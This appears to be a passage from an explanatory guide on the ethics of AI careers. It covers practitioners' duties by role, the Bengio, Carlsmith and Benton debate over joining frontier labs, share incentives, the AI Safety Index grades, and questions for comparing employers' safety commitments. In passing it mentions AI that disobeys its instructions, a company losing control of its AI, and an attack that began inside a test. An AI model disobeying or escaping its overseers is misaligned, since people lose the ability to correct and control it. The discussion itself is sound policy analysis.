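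Congress could undo some of these protections by preempting state AI laws. In December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and allied groups urged it not to, arguing that preemption would also remove safeguards for whistleblowers.

### Duties by role

Capability researchers do the most to speed up AI, and their skills are scarce. Before making a model stronger, they should find out what their company will do if the model proves dangerous and whether the safeguards it would need are ready. They should refuse work that would break the company's safety framework and tell their colleagues, because refusing has more effect when people do it together. Researchers who agree with Kokotajlo that scaling up AI is wrong should stop doing it. Those who think it is justified should decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, because a bad result is easy to explain away after months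 of work on a model.

Safety researchers do less to create the danger, but they know the most about it, and other people rely on their word that a model is safe. They should report their results honestly, including their doubts, and object if the company presents those results as more reassuring than they are. Someone who helps write a risk report shares responsibility for what it leaves out. SB 53 protects safety researchers more clearly than any other group, so in California they have less excuse for keeping quiet about a catastrophic danger.

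A product engineer who builds an app on another company's model has little influence over the pace of frontier AI, and so owes little on that issue. But product engineers may be the first to see an app harming its users, as with companion chatbots. They should test for foreseeable harm, take complaints seriously, keep records and refuse to release a feature that they know endangers children. Such harm is easier to document than the risks of superintelligence, so under De George's conditions a product engineer can be obliged to go public when a researcher worried about those risks would have a choice.

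Managers can order delays that other staff can only request. During the argument over the Challenger launch, the head of engineering gave his approval after an executive told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". An AI manager can guard against such pressure by setting the conditions for release before testing begins. Managers should also pass warnings upwards without softening them, and protect the people who raised them.

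Senior executives owe the most, because they choose the company's contract terms, release dates and position on new laws. An executive who believes competition prevents the company from delaying a release alone should support rules that would make its rivals delay too. An engineer may fairly say the market left little choice, but executives who lobby against such rules have helped create that pressure.

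## Choosing an employer on its safety commitments

Practitioners have the most freedom before they accept a job. They can compare offers, ask awkward questions and turn a job down without losing a salary or shares. But people who take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about whether to work for a frontier AI company at all.

### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter in the newsletter Transformer to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) begins by admitting that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, and he gave it up only after he saw from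 ChatGPT how far the field had advanced.

Bengio argues that no company or country, including the United States and China, is prepared to build AI safely. He thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies are asking for it. He accepts that chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors. But he rejects the claim that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each company's claim that only it would use a self-improving system morally.

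Bengio also grants that there are "real reasons" to stay, because staff have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. He says he is not judging those who stay, but asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may endanger humanity. He quotes Jacob Coxon's account in TIME of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

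In the letter, Bengio also asks readers to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, or organisations like it. He therefore has a motive to underrate what safety teams inside companies can achieve, just as members of those teams have a motive to overrate it.

The effect of his advice would depend on which staff followed it. Progress would probably slow if many of the people who make models more capable left, but if the safety researchers left, the company might train the same models on the same schedule with less cautious people checking them.

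### Carlsmith's case for joining

In October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic write its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) is about as bleak as Bengio about the danger. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He does not think any of them has an adequate plan for superintelligence, or that the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. He writes that in a wiser world none of these companies, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build superintelligence.

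He joined because he thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. A frontier company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support good regulation. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He also thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, so his decision does not depend entirely on whether Anthropic's overall effect is good.

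Carlsmith answers several objections to his choice:

- Most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, in which case a better constitution would not help much. He gives this some weight but thinks the work is still worth trying.
- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and leaves other organisations short of talent. He accepts that he is making this worse.
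- A company may restrict what its staff say. He agreed in advance that he would need approval only for writing about his own work at Anthropic. If he finds he cannot write as freely as he wants, he will regard that as a strong reason to leave.
- Outsiders may take his arrival as an endorsement. He published the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement is.

Carlsmith makes his most important concession in a footnote, where he says he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would be very expensive. In another footnote, he says that a fair comparison with a world without Anthropic must include what its staff would be doing instead. Anthropic's existence may have changed little if they would have been building models at OpenAI, but the public may have lost a great deal if they would have been advising governments.

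Events since he wrote the essay support both sides. Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause and reached the threshold it set for AI-accelerated research, but it has also let in outside evaluators and delayed a training run.

### Benton's move to an evaluator

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that many safety researchers feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue and less conscientious people may take their place if they stop.

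Benton thinks companies could develop the technical means to control the pace of AI, but that they lack political support and protection from antitrust law. Political support is unlikely while outsiders cannot see what the most advanced systems are doing, because a company could lose control of its AI without the public finding out. Benton therefore wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

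Moving to an outside evaluator is a third option besides staying and leaving the field. Anthropic lost a safety researcher to METR, which gained someone who knows how such a company works. METR has also had a team inside Anthropic since October, so people who leave a frontier company for an evaluator may still be able to study its models. However, they can no longer change a model directly, and they need the company's permission to see it.

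All three fear roughly the same outcome, but they differ about what a company will do when safety becomes expensive and how much a person can achieve outside one. Bengio, who is pessimistic about the companies, is optimistic about the alternatives. Carlsmith has more hope for Anthropic, though not much confidence. Benton expects companies to behave better only if outsiders can check them.

### Safety jobs and capability jobs

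80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) says that such a job could be the most useful one for some readers and extremely harmful for others. The advice became more cautious in 2024, when the organisation changed its claim that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce the risks to "some roles". 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs.

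The roles it recommends include alignment research, writing safety policies, and protecting models from theft. It suggests generally avoiding work whose main effects include bringing powerful AI closer, which it says covers most jobs at frontier companies. Sales and marketing staff speed up AI too, because they bring in the money that pays for the next model.

Coxon and Benton left Anthropic within a few weeks of each other, but they had done very different work. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that he had worked on pretraining. His resignation withdrew effort from making models more capable, whereas Benton's moved effort from one kind of safety work to another.

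Some jobs are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce better-rated ones. The technique began as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which attracted users and investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

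In 2024, 80,000 Hours said that work after pretraining was less likely to speed up AI than building larger models. That part of its advice is out of date. Reinforcement learning, which is done after pretraining, has since produced some of the largest gains in capability, so a post-training job can no longer count as comparatively harmless.

A candidate can ask what would happen if the post stayed empty for a year. If the next model would come out later or be less capable, the job is largely capability work. If the model would come out on the same day but with less testing, the job is largely safety work. If customers would refuse to buy the model without this person's work, the job is both, regardless of its title.

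80,000 Hours argues that accepting a harmful job probably adds to the harm, even if someone else would otherwise do it, because companies usually offer a job to the candidate they expect to do it best.

People who decide not to work at a frontier company have more options than they did in 2023. 80,000 Hours' guide *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, updated in September 2026, lists policy, security, advocacy, grantmaking and work on China, among other paths. Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, told its podcast host, Qureshi, in May that not everyone needs to base their plans on AI matching human abilities by 2029. A senior official can use their influence now, but a new graduate may have more after several years of training.

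### Pay, shares and colleagues

Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and after the first year she begins to suspect that her work is dangerous. Leaving would cost her $3 million, so she has a strong motive to find reasons to dismiss her suspicion. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should for this reason.

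Shares can also affect smaller decisions. As Carlsmith points out, employees who own shares may lose money if they help their company choose safety over commercial success. The conflict is worst for executives, who have the most shares and the most influence. Anthropic's share price rose after its training delay, so investors don't always punish caution, but they would probably punish a decision to leave the race.

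Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now because he wanted the freedom they would give him and his family, and the chance to donate some of the money. He plans to arrange his finances so that he could afford to resign or have the shares lose their value. He also points out that if only safety staff were expected to refuse shares, their pay would fall far below that of capability researchers, and some talented people would choose capability work instead. Companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

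Colleagues may influence people more than money does. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee said that friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know put much more pressure on their judgement than shares did. Another reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted feared that safety-minded staff would worry less simply because their colleagues worried less. Bengio's motivated reasoning came from attachment to his research, so refusing shares would not have prevented it.

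Advisers have interests too. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, has been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism, the movement behind 80,000 Hours, has grown too close to AI companies. This is a reason to consult someone outside that circle as well, though it does not show that any particular advice is wrong.

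Before starting, a new employee can write down what would make them leave, give a copy to a friend outside the industry and set a date to review it together. They can also keep their living costs low enough for a nonprofit's salary to cover.

### Six questions to ask

These questions can help a candidate compare employers:

1. *Is the commitment specific and dated?* Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "take safety seriously". They can show that it started a training run before finishing the tests it had promised.
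2. *Who can change it, and how often have they done so?* Reading the oldest version beside the newest shows whether the promise has become stronger or weaker. The date of each change may show whether it followed new evidence or a rival's release.
3. *Can outsiders verify it?* The best sign is an evaluator who may publish without the company's approval and has already criticised it.
4. *What happened when keeping it cost money?* A promise that has never been expensive is largely untested. Useful evidence includes a late product, a refused contract or a lost customer.
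5. *May staff speak after leaving?* Candidates should ask to see the exit agreement as well as the employment contract. OpenAI's former ban on criticism was in papers that staff received when they left.
6. *What will this particular job speed up?* The person who would be the candidate's manager can usually answer this better than a recruiter.

When candidates assess an employer, strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A precise promise is worth little if the chief executive can cancel it within days. Even a company with excellent commitments may offer a job that mainly speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

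### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the results for the three leading companies:

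| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** |

The scores use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

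Each of the six areas counts equally towards the overall score, but a candidate may care about some much more than others. Almost any weighting would still put the top three companies in the same order. Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI was narrowly ahead, and OpenAI did at least as well as Google DeepMind in every area. But someone who mainly fears losing control of advanced AI will find little difference between them, because the experts gave all three poor grades for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling such systems.

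The experts also found that Meta, like the three leaders, had weakened its promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that voluntary safeguards were eroding before governments had found a lasting replacement.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, could not verify what companies said about themselves, and it acknowledges that a low grade may reflect secrecy instead of poor practice. A candidate who can question staff may therefore learn things the index's experts could not. The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the arrival of METR's team at Anthropic and the autumn's training delay. In early December the institute still listed this edition as its latest.

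The institute is not neutral either. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute also chose the experts, although it says it selected people without conflicts of interest and left the grading to them.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

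The table applies the first five questions to the three companies, using the experts' findings and events up to early December 2026.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Most detailed framework, but few numerical thresholds | Fairly detailed, but thresholds are hard to measure | Broader since its latest update, but thresholds are hard to measure |
| Who can change it? | The company, which dropped its general pledge to pause in 2026 | The company, whose leaders can also overrule its safety advisers | The company, and it is unclear who else could stop a release |
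| Outside checks? | METR has a team inside, but Anthropic can remove sensitive details | Broad outside testing, and a promise to admit evaluators | Some outside testing, but no formal audit |
| Kept at a cost? | Delayed training and refused the Pentagon's terms | Paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Google gave up Project Maven, then dropped its promise about weapons |
| Free to speak? | Published whistleblower policy | Published whistleblower policy, but a disputed dismissal | No published whistleblower policy, and complaints of retaliation |

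Anthropic has the best evidence on outside checks and costly decisions. Its record on speech is fairly good, though not spotless. In 2024 it admitted that some departing staff had signed agreements not to criticise it, and released them. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported Coxon's warning while working there. Anthropic is weakest on durability, because in February it removed the promise that would have cost it most. Shaya Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues also gives candidates reason to fear that good intentions could make the company race harder.

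OpenAI tests its models for an unusually broad range of dangers. But it told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff were already using it widely. That order matters more since the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test. A candidate could ask whether OpenAI has changed the order, and whether it has kept Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators employee-like access.

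Google DeepMind does not depend on outside investors, so it could more easily be cautious. But the experts could not tell who besides senior executives had the power to stop a dangerous release, so a candidate should ask. Leaving can also be harder. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

For a safety job, Anthropic therefore looks like the best of the three, provided the candidate expects its managers to act on bad results. For a capability job, it could be the worst, because it is pursuing recursive self-improvement and a talented pretraining researcher there might speed up the most dangerous part of the race, however careful the company is otherwise. Moving to a rival would not solve this problem.

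### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. LawZero (2025) promised researchers a place that puts safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero had raised $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the safety index. In October 2026, Bengio said that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million.

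LawZero has no shareholders and no product to rush to market. But its $200 million is about a seven-hundredth of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before its public share sale. A researcher who moves to LawZero gives up much of the computing power that Bengio admits is a reason to stay at a frontier company. LawZero has also never had to choose between keeping a promise and earning a lot of revenue, so its resolve is less tested than Anthropic's.

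The questions about promises still apply to a nonprofit like LawZero. Governments may want it to help their own AI industries, and a method that makes AI more trustworthy could also make it more capable. A candidate should ask what LawZero would do with such a method, who would decide whether to publish it, and whether its government funding comes with conditions.

### An engineer who builds ordinary products

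Most engineers who work with AI will never choose between frontier companies. Suppose one has offers from two start-ups that sell schools homework tutors built on the same frontier model. If a start-up pays its supplier $1 million a year and the supplier's revenue is $20 billion, those payments make up 0.005% of that revenue. The engineer can therefore largely ignore their effect on the pace of frontier AI and concentrate on how each tutor would affect the children who use it.

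The first start-up says that child safety is its top priority. The second has a written rule that it won't release an update until testers have tried 500 conversations about self-harm, bullying and abuse. Its head of safety is the only person who can waive the rule, and must tell the schools when doing so. Last spring the company delayed an update by three weeks and lost a customer. Schools can read its record of complaints.

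The second start-up is clearly the better choice on this evidence, even if the founders are equally sincere. Character.AI introduced its first major protections only around the time a bereaved mother sued it, so what a company does before any lawsuit is especially revealing. If only the first start-up makes a firm offer, the engineer could, before accepting, ask it to adopt a similar rule or to put the power to delay a release in the job description. A small company that badly needs an engineer may well agree.

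### Whether candidates can change companies

Dario Amodei thinks candidates can also influence the companies they turn down. He writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the other companies why they chose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

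Amodei is well placed to know why people join Anthropic, but he can't see most of what happens inside its competitors. He also has an interest in the claim, because it supports his case that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer. He does not name the practices or the companies.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that it could produce a false signal. Candidates want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, so some may cite a safety practice that had little to do with their decision. A competitor would then overestimate how many people it was losing over that practice. The false signal might do good for a while, but a company that adopted the practice to attract staff could drop it if it didn't bring in more people.

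Research on other workers supports the first step of Amodei's argument. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real firm and advertised data-entry jobs to more than 1,100 people. Describing the work as socially useful increased applications by 25%, about as much as raising pay by 36%. But data-entry workers are very different from researchers who have several job offers worth millions of dollars.

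Evidence about AI researchers is less direct. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, Zhang and colleagues found that about two-thirds wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. This doesn't show whether that view affected which jobs they took. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Safety may have attracted some of them, but so may Anthropic's rapid growth, its products or friends who already worked there.

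Companies copy one another's terms of employment. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares to vest, after xAI had made a similar change. This is good evidence that companies compete for recruits, but these terms concerned pay rather than safety commitments.

The spread of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account better. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, but it does not say that job candidates were the reason. Promises to pause are a harder test of that account. Safety-minded candidates would presumably value these promises highly, but pressure from recruits was evidently not enough to preserve them.

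Candidates may be able to persuade companies to publish more test results or improve their whistleblower policies, but a long delay would need much stronger pressure. Suppose a safety practice costs a company $20 million a year, and each researcher it loses to a more careful rival costs it $3 million. If the company loses five researchers a year because it hasn't adopted the practice, adopting it would still cost more than losing them. If it loses ten, adopting the practice would save money. If the practice is a pause that costs $500 million, the company would have to lose at least 167 researchers before pausing saved money.

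Better evidence would come from the companies that candidates reject. Many employers ask people why they turned down an offer. If OpenAI or Google published those answers by year, researchers could check whether complaints about a missing safety practice rose before the company adopted it, and whether a new law or a scandal came first.

Even without that evidence, a candidate can easily explain a refusal. "I chose Anthropic because it's safer" gives the other company nothing to act on. It would be more useful to write to both the recruiter and the manager who made the offer, saying that the company lost a recruit because outsiders tested its last model only after staff had begun using it. Someone who turns down all the frontier companies can do the same, without a new employer to please.
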